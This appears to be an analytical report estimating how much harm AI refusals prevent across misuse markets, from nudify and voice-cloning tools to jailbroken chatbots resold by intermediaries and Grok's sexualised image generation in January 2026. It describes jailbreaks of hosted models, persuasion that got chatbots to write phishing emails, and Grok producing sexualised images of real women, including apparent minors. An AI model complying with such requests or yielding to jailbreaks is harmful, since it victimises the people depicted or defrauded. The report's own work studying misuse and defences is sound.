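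Of the 155 apps, 109 (70%) completed all four swaps, 16 blocked only some, and 30 blocked all four. Half of the 16 inconsistent apps failed only on people with dark skin, including one with more than 100 million installs on Android. The researchers found no sign that popular apps were safer in general. Some apps warned users not to upload explicit pictures and then made the swap anyway.

None of the apps' store descriptions mentioned nudes, so a store that only looks for apps advertised as nudify tools would miss them all. The failure rate was 80% on Apple's store and 59% on Google's. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that the stores' policies may explain the gap, because Google requires apps with generative AI to block prohibited content and Apple had no specific rule. That is plausible, but different developers may also favour different stores.

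The test measured whether apps had a working filter and did not identify which models they used. For face-swapping apps, the filter matters more than the model. A simple face-swapping model takes two pictures and no written instruction, so it has no request to interpret or refuse. Zeng told Indicator that the underlying models weren't designed to avoid this use. The pictures have to be checked outside the model, and the 30 apps that blocked every attempt show that developers can do this. Those that charged for face swaps cost $5.30 on average, and the unsafe ones cost $5.47, so there is no sign that a filter makes the product more expensive.

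### Cloned voices

The best-known voice cloning companies are legitimate businesses that serve podcasters, advertisers and people who have trouble reading. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* examined six of them, using existing recordings of a Consumer Reports employee, and found that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), these four only asked users to tick a box or otherwise state that they had the legal right to clone the voice. The other two had somewhat better checks, but neither was reliable.

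An earlier investigation reached much the same conclusion. In April 2026 letters to four voice-cloning companies, Senator Maggie Hassan cites a 2024 examination of eight platforms by the news outlet Proof, which found that most made little or no attempt to establish that the speaker had agreed (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Hassan also asked the companies whether they screen for phrases that scammers commonly use, how many users they have banned for fraud, and how they stop those users coming back. We would learn much more about misuse from the answers than from any outside test.

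A later test suggests that at least one company had not solved the problem. In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) described trials of a service from one of the four companies that Consumer Reports had criticised. Opening an account required only an email address. The service now asked for a spoken script as well as a ticked box, but it did not confirm that the speaker had agreed. No filter stopped the testers from generating speech for several well-known scams, including a call from a grandchild who needs bail money. The complaint comes from an advocacy group asking regulators to act, so the company may dispute parts of it, but a regulator could repeat the test in an afternoon.

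Refusals by a frontier model make little difference to voice cloning, because a voice-cloning model turns text into sound regardless of the text's purpose. The voice-cloning company could screen each script with a language model first, and it should be fairly easy to flag one in which a grandchild asks for bail money and begs Grandma not to tell Mom and Dad. A screenwriter might submit the same lines, so the company would also need to look at the account and the voice.

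Live voice conversion is harder to screen because the software changes the fraudster's voice as they speak, so there is no written script to check. A September 2025 study by the security company NCC Group, which Hassan quotes, found that people with limited money and technical skill could get the tools. If they run the software on their own computers, no provider can screen what they say.

### Scams that combine several tools

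Romance and impersonation scammers often want more than one of these products. Open Measures' *‘Yahoo Boys’ Telegram Channels Adopt AI Tools and New Tactics*, published in October 2026, examined that year's posts in Telegram channels that openly identified with West African fraud networks, whose members are commonly called "Yahoo Boys". People there discussed generative AI models, face-swapping software and voice cloning. Some channel leaders sold "VIP classes" and packages of AI tools to would-be scammers.

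If romance scammers discuss AI on Telegram, that may partly explain why Sundriyal and colleagues found so little talk of it on Dread. But Open Measures chose channels with "yahoo" in their names and doesn't claim to cover all such activity. The four channels with most of the relevant posts were one-way broadcasts, which are better evidence of what scammers can buy and learn than of what they use every day. Hassan provides some evidence of use, quoting an FBI agent who describes romance scammers who offer to talk by phone and use AI to disguise their voice or appearance.

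A scammer who buys one of these packages gets a chatbot that writes affectionate messages, a face-swapping program for video calls, and a voice-cloning service. Only the chatbot is likely to be a frontier model, and its task looks the most innocent of the three. If it does refuse, the scammer can write the messages by hand and keep using the other two tools.

The table gives the most likely source for each product. The entries for chatbots and face-swapping apps are based on direct tests, while those for nudify tools and custom deepfakes depend more on inference.

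| Product | Usual model source | Does a frontier model's refusal reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chatbot for crime | Commercial model through an intermediary | Yes, unless the seller's jailbreak works |
| Sexual role-play chatbot advertised as uncensored | Altered open-weight model, often alongside commercial ones | Only when the customer selects a model that refuses |
| Scam messages and scripts | Mainstream chatbot, used directly or through an intermediary | Yes, but the request often looks innocent |
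| Nudify tool | Probably an open-weight image model | No |
| Custom deepfake image or video | Open-weight model, often adapted to one person | No |
| General image editor that takes written requests | Often a hosted model | Yes, if the editor uses a frontier model |
| Face-swapping app | Lawful product with a specialised model | No; the app's maker has to add a filter |
| Live face-swapping software | Specialised model, sometimes on the buyer's own computer | No |
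| Cloned voice | Lawful voice-cloning service, or software the buyer runs | No, though a chatbot may refuse to write the script |

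## Calculating how much harm a refusal prevents

The harm a refusal prevents is the harm that would have occurred without it minus the harm that occurs with it, so the amount depends on what the refused person does next. The provider can count its refusals but usually can't see what followed, because it has no record of what people do elsewhere.

### The argument that refusals achieve little

Substitution occurs when a blocked user turns to another tool or method for the same purpose. If nearly all blocked users do this, and the alternative is as good, refusals achieve very little. Rescorla (2026) makes a version of this argument in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. Rescorla calls safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective", points out that sophisticated users can turn to open models, and concludes that managing the risk means focusing on the downstream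 effects of misuse.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Equivalent tools are available elsewhere.
2. Offenders know where to find them.
3. Switching is cheap.
4. The substitute works as well as the original.

The availability of substitutes varies by product. Nudify tools and voice-cloning services rarely depend on a model that would refuse, so the premise is plainly true for them. It looks weaker for criminal chatbots, because sellers would have little reason to keep reselling commercial models if a free downloadable model worked equally well. But the substitute doesn't have to be AI. A romance scammer can write to one victim by hand, though probably not to fifty at once.

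Whether people know where to find a seller depends on how openly the sellers advertise. Someone looking for a nudify site may need only one search. Buying a criminal chatbot is harder, and some sellers take the money and send nothing.

Switching is usually cheap, at about $30 for a set of jailbreaking instructions. But it also takes time, exposes the buyer to fraud, and gives an impulsive person a chance to reconsider. A fraud group with paid staff will hardly notice these obstacles, but a teenager with a grudge might.

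Whether the substitute works as well depends on the task. Almost any recent model can write a convincing love letter, but breaking into a well-defended network may take the best model available.

These premises must all be true of the same person for that person to switch. If 80% of refused users have an alternative available, 80% know where to find one, and 80% can switch cheaply, and these conditions are independent, only 51% would switch. In practice, people who know where to look also tend to be able to afford it, so the real share would be higher, but the argument is still weaker than each premise suggests on its own.

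Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, also doubt that refusals do much, but their reason is that a model often can't detect the harm in a request, such as one for a phishing email that reads like any other. The model then complies, so the offender doesn't need a substitute. They would put most of the defences outside the model, in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. But they accept that refusing all nude images is worthwhile, since a company loses much less by it than by refusing to write emails. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), objects to blanket statements in either direction. Comparing cases requires a way to combine these considerations.

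### The formula

Divide the people who attempt some kind of abuse into groups that behave similarly, calculate the following for each group, and add up the results:

**Harm prevented = N × b × (1 − s × q) × h**

- N is the number of attempts.
- b is the share of attempts that refusals block.
- s is the share of blocked users who substitute.
- q is how harmful the substitute is relative to the original, where 1 means equally harmful.
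- h is the harm per successful attempt.

N × b is the number of blocked attempts. A share s of these resume by other means and do q times as much harm, so s × q is the fraction of the blocked harm that happens anyway. Refusals prevent the remaining fraction, 1 − s × q, which is 1 if nobody substitutes and 0 if everyone finds an equally good substitute.

The result can be negative, because a refused user might leave a monitored service for a private model that helps with things the original never would have. If s is 0.95 and q is 1.1, then s × q is 1.045, so the refusals slightly increase harm.

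An attempt here means a whole project, such as one scam or one fake image. A persistent user may reword the same request twenty times, and someone who succeeds on the twentieth try hasn't been blocked. The formula leaves out people who never ask because they expect a refusal, so it understates how useful refusals are. It also leaves out the harm to honest users whose requests the model turns down.

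### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. In this example, every attempt succeeds unless a refusal blocks it, and one unit of harm is the harm from one casual user's success.

| | Casual users | Organised groups |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (N) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share blocked (b) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Share of those who substitute (s) | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Relative harm of the substitute (q) | 1 | 0.9 |
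| Harm per success (h) | 1 | 100 |
| Harm without refusals | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| **Harm prevented** | **6,300** | **8,700** |

Refusals block 9,000 of the casual users' attempts. Of these, 2,700 go ahead with another tool, so refusals prevent 6,300 units of harm. For organised groups, refusals block 600 attempts, but 570 of these still go ahead at 90% of the original harm. Refusals therefore prevent the equivalent of 87 attempts at 100 units each, or 8,700 units.

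In total, refusals stop 58% of the attempts that would have succeeded, but they prevent only 15,000 of 110,000 units of harm, or just under 14%. Refusals mostly stop casual users, while most of the harm comes from groups that find another way.

An AI company that counted refused requests as harm prevented would report that it blocked 9,600 of 11,000 attempts, or 87%. If it also credited each refusal with preventing the full harm of the attempt, it would claim to have prevented 69,000 units of harm, 4.6 times the true figure.

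Critics can make the opposite mistake of assuming that every refused user switched to an equivalent tool because one is available online. This sets s to 1 for both groups, which removes the benefit among casual users and reduces the total to 6,000 units, or 40% of the true figure. Estimating s requires evidence of what refused users did, which a list of available tools doesn't provide.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

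| Assumption changed | Casual users | Organised groups | Total prevented | Share of all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,300 | 8,700 | 15,000 | 14% |
| Casual users' s falls to 0.1 | 8,100 | 8,700 | 16,800 | 15% |
| Casual users' s rises to 0.9 | 900 | 8,700 | 9,600 | 9% |
| Organised groups' s falls to 0.9 | 6,300 | 11,400 | 17,700 | 16% |
| Organised groups' s rises to 1 | 6,300 | 6,000 | 12,300 | 11% |
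| Organised groups' q falls to 0.5 | 6,300 | 31,500 | 37,800 | 34% |
| Organised groups' q rises to 1 | 6,300 | 3,000 | 9,300 | 8% |

For organised groups, a change of 0.1 in either s or q moves the total by 5,000 to 6,000 units. But people who live off fraud will nearly always look for another way, so s can't plausibly be far below 1, while the quality of what they find can vary much more. The most important unknown in this example is therefore q for organised groups, meaning how much worse off they are with the next best tool.

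Even if the model blocked every attempt by both groups, and substitution stayed the same, the harm prevented would rise from 15,000 to 21,500 units, still under 20% of all the harm.

Small-scale offenders could change the result. Suppose they make 2,000 attempts at 20 units of harm each, refusals block 80% of them, and q is 0.9. If these offenders substitute as rarely as casual users (s = 0.3), refusals prevent about 23,400 units. If they substitute as often as organised groups (s = 0.95), refusals prevent about 4,600. That difference is larger than the total for the other two groups, and it is hard to know in advance which assumption is more accurate. Evidence about what these offenders do after a refusal would therefore be especially valuable.

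### How intermediaries spread the cost

The formula treats substitution as a fixed share, although people presumably substitute more when it takes less effort. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, model the effort directly. They multiply the yearly number of attempts by the damage per success and by the average chance of success:

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

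Here a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how much time offenders are willing to spend. Getting around safeguards takes extra time. Suppose an offender would have a 50% chance of success after 30 days with an unrestricted model, and evading the safeguards takes another 60 days. The offender now needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success, and many offenders would give up before then. The developer estimates the extra time by paying a team of testers to get past the safeguards.

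Clymer and colleagues built their model for large-scale harm caused by a lone novice who has less than $30,000 and works on it for more than two weeks. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes that safeguards only slow offenders down and that they keep sending the same requests to the same assistant, so it doesn't cover someone who switches to a competitor. It therefore doesn't fit the customers of a misuse market well, since they may give up or switch within minutes. But it does show that a breakable safeguard can reduce harm if breaking it takes longer than offenders are willing to keep trying.

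Intermediaries weaken this effect because one seller can get around a model's safeguards on behalf of many customers. If a seller spends $5,000 doing this and has 1,000 customers, the safeguards add $5 to the cost of serving each one, whereas an offender working alone would have to pay the whole $5,000. Doubling the cost of defeating the safeguards would add only another $5 per customer, which is small next to subscription prices of $30 to $200 a month.

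How often the seller has to pay matters more. For a seller with 1,000 customers, if the provider repairs the weakness every week and each repair costs the seller another $5,000, the added cost is about $22 per customer per month. With daily repairs it would be $150, and the cheaper subscriptions would no longer cover it. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that updates its safeguards every 24 hours and buys jailbreaks on black markets when they become cheap enough for a novice. Real repairs may not break every workaround, so these figures are upper limits. Small sellers are more vulnerable, since with 20 customers the original $5,000 comes to $250 each.

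Intermediaries also make casual users more like organised groups, because a person with no skill can buy the same workaround as a professional. In the worked example, raising casual users' s from 0.3 to 0.9 removes six sevenths of the benefit in that group. A customer who buys access after a direct refusal has substituted, even if the same model ends up answering. An analyst should count that customer under s and leave b unchanged, to avoid counting the same failure twice.

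### Marginal risk and open-weight models

The debate over whether developers should publish their models' weights involves almost the same calculation. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what closed models or older technology already make possible. Their framework has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, establishes how much of this harm already occurs, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to the harm, assesses how easily new defences could counter the added harm, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

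They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. Those six may still be correct, but they aren't enough on their own to show that open models had increased the risk.

Using this framework, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for fake intimate images but low for automated searches for software flaws. People had made fake intimate images with photo-editing software for years, and one Telegram bot had already produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open models could learn a specific person's likeness, non-experts could use the results, and many of the models ran on a phone or laptop. Attackers already had tools to search for software flaws, and defenders could use AI too.

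The second judgement is now outdated. In 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. An assessment of marginal risk applies to the models and defences of its time, so anyone relying on an old one should redo it.

Marginal risk and harm prevented both depend on how good the alternatives are. If offenders can easily get an equivalent tool, one more unrestricted model adds little harm, and one more refusal prevents little. It is therefore inconsistent to argue that refusals are vital for some task but that an equally capable open model adds no risk. The two decisions also affect each other, since publishing a capable model raises q for every competitor's blocked users.

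The main objection to the framework comes from this interaction. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that risk could grow exponentially if each developer compares its new model only with those already released. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a tolerable level of risk first. Ten successive releases that each raise the harm by 5% would together raise it by 63%, though no single increase would look alarming.

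Companies can make the same mistake with refusals. Each could correctly say that dropping its refusals would do little harm, because offenders can already use a competitor's model. But if all of them refused, organised groups might have to settle for something much worse. In the worked example, reducing q from 0.9 to 0.5 increases the harm prevented in that group from 8,700 to 31,500 units. A regulator should therefore estimate how much harm the main providers' refusals prevent together, as well as separately.

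Developers use such comparisons. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss with models that people could already use, and gave the comparison extra weight because a developer can do little after release. But the evidence remains limited. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the added risk of open-weight models as unclear, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations don't systematically compare a model with the alternatives.

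### How far open-weight models are behind

If frontier models are far ahead of open-weight models, an offender they refuse has to settle for something worse, so q is low and refusals prevent more harm. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives the latest estimate of the gap. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score on a general capability index that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

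Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day every day since. The next strong open release will narrow it again. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, but those matter less here because offenders can't use them.

Other measurements put open models further behind closed ones. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for January to May 2026. On cyber capabilities, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*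 found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained on.

A recent example from hacking shows how useful such a lead can be. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. It limited access to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but other testers also rank GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model for hacking.

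During those five months, an offender whom the frontier models refused had no close substitute. If q for organised groups were 0.2 in the worked example, refusals would prevent 48,600 units of harm in that group instead of 8,700. Across both groups, they would prevent about half of all harm. This benefit shrinks as open models catch up, so its lasting value depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

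A lead of a few months makes much less difference to most fraud. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months and concludes that either kind of model can handle tasks of under eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its conclusion is plausible for a sales script or a fake dating profile, which a person could write in an afternoon. For work like that, q is probably already close to 1. It would stay there even if frontier models pulled much further ahead, because the open models people have already downloaded will still write scripts as well as they do today.

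Running costs are unlikely to deter many people either. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with either of two closed models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that got less far. The strongest open models need specialised hardware, but an intermediary can rent it and share the cost among customers. Offenders who run a model privately at home have to use a less capable one, though Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the abilities of frontier models within a year or less.

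## What the evidence shows about refusals so far

Nobody has followed a group of refused users to see what they did next, so the share who turn to a substitute is a guess for every product in this trade. The available evidence is indirect and comes from offenders' complaints to one another about safeguards, a mass-market image editor that strengthened its weak safeguards within a week, and tests in which researchers asked chatbots for scam messages and sent the results to volunteers.

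### What offenders write about safeguards

The most thorough study of offenders' own discussions is by Hughes and colleagues at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde. They searched an archive of cybercrime forums for AI-related words and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025. Their search terms included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt", so some of these threads presumably have little to do with AI.

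Two researchers analysed 3,203 of the threads closely, and one of them went through more than 20,000 further discussions. They chose 300 of the threads at random and another 300 from across the main topics. They used a language model to pick the other 2,603, which seemed to be about AI-assisted coding. About a fifth of the model's picks were irrelevant, and it was nearly always wrong about finer questions, such as whether AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. The researchers also found that its picks alone would have been misleading, because long discussions of AI coding are rare on these forums. The other 600 threads gave a fairer picture of what people were doing.

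Up to late 2024, sellers regularly advertised chatbots built for crime. Forum members were very interested, but they mostly asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking. Researchers saw no significant evidence of novices using these chatbots successfully. After one well-known service closed, people claiming to be its developers wrote that it had been nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT.

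Interest moved to jailbreaking mainstream models, which worked well at first. After late 2024, forum members became frustrated because working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days to a week. Some went back to older jailbreaks for offline models, which keep working because nobody updates the models. But these models were slower, needed a lot of computing power and gave much worse results. Members also reported that DeepSeek's models had lighter safeguards than American ones.

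Hughes and colleagues call this compelling evidence that safeguards make it harder for novices to use AI for crime at scale. Jailbreaks stop working quickly, which also raises intermediaries' costs.

It is harder to show how much harm this friction prevents. Novices could fail because the model refused, or because they couldn't use what it gave them. The criminal chatbots offer a rough way to separate these explanations, because their sellers had supposedly removed the refusals. Users still complained that they couldn't get usable code without a lot of expert help. If a novice's best tool in 2025 was still a ready-made script, a chatbot's refusal made little difference to that person. But some of the criminal chatbots ran on weak models. A frontier model that never refused might have helped novices much more, and no forum member had one to try.

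Another problem is that someone with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it private, because the AI company will fix it once it becomes known. The researchers respond that when a method works, someone on these forums usually starts selling it, and that a member who could demonstrate real gains would also win status. This is fairly persuasive for open forums, but less so for private groups and large criminal operations, which the study doesn't cover. The researchers also accept that some communities may have moved to messaging apps.

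They later added data up to 10 July 2026 and read 575 threads from the enlarged collection. The biggest change was that forum members began using Anthropic's Claude for coding on a large scale from January onwards. They overwhelmingly used it for ordinary software that any business needs, legal or illegal. Refusals can't do much about this, because any programmer might make the same request. Skilled members still benefited most, while beginners complained about projects that they couldn't maintain or sell. Jailbreaks had become more elaborate, which the researchers take as a sign that the companies' efforts to stop them were fairly successful. There were also more scams in which sellers offered access to Claude that they didn't have.

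Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of fake-nude services as an inexpensive way to measure how well safeguards work, reasoning that stronger safeguards make such services costlier to run. One forum seller charged $1 per picture in 2023, or $75 for 90. By 2026 the usual price on nudify sites was $0.10 to $0.50 for each additional image. This drop is poor evidence that safeguards weakened, because nudify tools rarely depend on a model that refuses, and competition and cheaper computing also push prices down. Prices would be a better measure for jailbroken access to hosted models, where the seller's costs depend on the safeguards.

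### Whether the autumn's cyberattacks contradict the forum study

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. It said attackers had combined automated hacking software, originally designed for security testing, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets other software use a hosted model, and these resellers are intermediaries who sell that access. The NCSC found that the automated attacks were faster and more exhaustive than those by people working without such software, and cheap to run in large numbers.

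This seems to conflict with the forum study, which found little disruption to hacking and a low opinion of offline models. Timing probably explains much of the difference, since the forum data stop in July. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the surge in software fixes. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation. So the increase either began in the autumn or became visible only then.

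Open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.3, had also become better at hacking by then. The timing fits the NCSC's account, but nobody has shown which models the attackers used.

Hughes and colleagues read what members of open forums write, while the NCSC hears from organisations that have been attacked, but the two sources largely agree on the nature of the threat. According to the NCSC, attackers exploited no new weaknesses, the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of what they did. Hughes and colleagues similarly think that AI mainly speeds up work that offenders already knew how to do.

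The evidence therefore does not really conflict about events up to July 2026, but one finding from the forums probably no longer holds. If open models are now cheap and capable enough for automated attacks, hackers whose requests are refused have a much better substitute than they had in 2025, and refusals prevent less harm than they did then.

The warning also describes two groups of attackers: those who buy from an illegal reseller and those who run an open-weight model themselves. An AI company should treat them differently because its safeguards may still reach the first group but not the second. Martin's report gives no figures for the size of either group or for the rise.

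### Grok's image editing in January 2026

The Grok episode is the closest thing to a natural experiment on refusals, because a product with a mass audience had weak safeguards that its owner then tightened under pressure. Users of X could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok's public account to show her in a bikini, and the account would post the altered picture publicly. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 20,000 images that the account generated between 25 December and 1 January. People in minimal attire appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

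On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, written for The New York Times, that demand then rose sharply. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about fourteen times as many.

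Three groups independently estimated how many of these images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues used AI models to sort 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 and scaled up the result, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The researcher Genevieve Oh analysed one 24-hour period, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

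| Estimate | Period | What it counted | Total | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 160,000 (calculated) | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million | 8,300 (calculated) |
| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | Sexualised images of men, women or children | Just over 3 million | 11,400 (calculated) |

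The highest estimate is less than twice the lowest, which is good agreement given the different periods and definitions. But CCDH included people in underwear or swimwear in its definition of "sexualised", so its total is not a count of fake nudes. Daffalla and colleagues describe Oh's 6,700 an hour as fake intimate images, which is a narrower category than the one Oh counted. CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which implies more than 23,000 overall. With so few cases, chance alone could put that figure off by about a fifth in either direction.

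Regulators reacted quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok, and that the British prime minister was open to banning the platform. Overnight on 8–9 January, X limited Grok's image generation to paying users, which Conger and colleagues say significantly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, X blocked all users from using Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing. Grok then stopped responding to most requests for bikinis, but it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

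AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), an update to Bouchaud's study, found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The total number of images was also falling, so the number of sexualised images must have fallen faster than their share. For example, if total output halved while the share fell from 50% to 10%, there would be 90% fewer sexualised images.

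This drop is a little hard to attribute to the second restriction, because it happened before X introduced that restriction or at the same time. The first restriction explains why there were fewer images, but not why a smaller share were sexualised, unless paying users wanted different things. AI Forensics thinks X had added some safeguards, and X may have done so before announcing them. A passing fad could also have contributed.

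### Separating requests from images

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted over 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most were from late December to 11 January. Users still posted more than 33,000 of these requests in February and 15,000 in March, although Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling them.

These figures measure demand, but they miss much of it. Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, several times the number of requests that the Institute found in five months. Unless each request produced several images, the keyword search must have missed most of the requests.

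The restrictions do not account for the whole fall in requests. A joke by the platform's owner had set off the craze, and heavy press coverage followed. In the Institute's monitoring sample, posts covering news about synthetic intimate imagery rose from 3,307 in December to 18,510 in January. Interest would have faded eventually without any restriction. Requests more than halved between February and March, long after both restrictions had taken effect. People may have learned that asking was useless, or become bored.

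The share of requests that Grok fulfilled measures the safeguards better because it doesn't depend on how many people ask. If Grok refused nearly all of February's 33,000 requests, the safeguards on X were blocking nearly everything by then, regardless of press coverage. Researchers could estimate this share for each day of January by matching a sample of requests to Grok's replies, which would also show how much each restriction contributed.

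### Where Grok's users could go instead

The nearest substitute was Grok's own app and website, which the restrictions on X didn't cover. AI Forensics found that users could make far more explicit images there, including full nudity and sexual acts, and on 19 January AI Forensics was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors. A user whom Grok refused on X could therefore get a worse image from the app, but the app didn't publish it under the woman's own photograph for her followers to see. Ending that form of publication would have been a benefit even if every refused user had switched to the app.

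IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes a later test in which several of Grok's rivals blocked the problematic prompts, while Google's Gemini rejected one and complied with another. Hosted image tools can refuse such requests when their owners want them to.

The Institute's visitor data don't show whether users moved to nudify sites. They give only a total for its ten busiest sites from December to February, so they can't show whether traffic rose after 9 or 14 January. Monthly figures for a fixed list of sites would be a start. Links on X led to over 1.3 million visits to those ten sites in the same period, so X could get better evidence by checking whether users whose requests Grok refused were more likely to follow such links afterwards.

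Outside researchers might approach the question the way *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) approached another regulatory shock. The paper examined activity on an anonymous image board around the passage of the Take It Down Act, an American law against publishing intimate images without consent. The researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other boards, to estimate what would have happened without the law. The board where people request sexual images averaged 3,294 more posts than its control. In the researchers' sample, 86.1% of posts there were requests for synthetic intimate images.

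The change was the largest among ten boards. That is the strongest result a comparison of ten can give, but it would still occur one time in ten by chance. Some of the extra requests may also have come from users of the biggest forum for sexual deepfakes, which closed in early May 2025, soon after the House of Representatives passed the law. Even so, a comparison of this kind would be much more informative about Grok than a graph of requests rising and falling.

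*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos of real people on the same image board from 27 January to 8 March 2026. Around 56% of the items showed people who weren't celebrities. A commercial detector attributed over 42% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and about two thirds of the videos to a single open-weight video model. These attributions are estimates, but much of the material was evidently made with open-weight models, out of reach of any company's refusals. The data begin after Grok's restrictions, so they can't show whether Grok's users moved to the board.

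By Conger and colleagues' estimate, Grok posted as many sexualised images of women in about three hours as this board's users shared in 41 days. The board's content was generally more explicit, so each image probably did more harm. But most of Grok's users would presumably never have found the board, let alone learned to run a model. Refusals seem most valuable when an easy-to-use tool is available to millions of people who weren't looking for one.

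### Tests with phishing emails and romance scams

In *We set out to craft the perfect phishing scam*, Reuters (2025) asked six major chatbots for phishing emails aimed at older people. Some refused when the purpose was obvious, but mild persuasion or a weak excuse often changed their answers. Reuters and the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding then sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% of the volunteers clicked on a link.

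That figure shows that the emails could work, but not how much the chatbots contributed, because there were no human-written emails to compare them with. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues had made that comparison in a 2024 experiment with 101 people, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Personalised emails from an automated AI system got 54% of recipients to click, the same rate as emails by human experts. Generic phishing emails got 12%. Since the AI's only advantage over the experts was saving time, a group with skilled writers could replace it by doing more work, whereas a lone offender might have to use the generic email.

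Romance scams may be different. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had volunteers exchange messages for a week with human operators and an AI agent, without knowing which was which. Then 46% complied with a harmless request from the AI, and 18% with one from the humans. If that held for real scams, a fraudster who lost access to AI and went back to human operators would succeed only about 40% as often. By the formula for harm prevented, each effective refusal would then prevent a great deal of harm.

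But romance-scam conversations may contain almost nothing for a model to refuse. The same researchers ran such conversations through popular safety filters, which flagged none of them. The messages can look like ordinary friendly chat for weeks, until somebody mentions an investment. Filters are different from a model's own refusals, but both have this difficulty. The study was also small, and installing something for a new friend is a much smaller step than sending them your savings.

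### Where refusals have a measured effect

Combining this evidence with what is known about the models behind each product gives the following picture.

| Product | Main buyers | Effect of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Image editing in a mass-market chatbot | Casual users | Large fall in sexualised images on X, though fading interest may explain part of it; no measurement of substitution |
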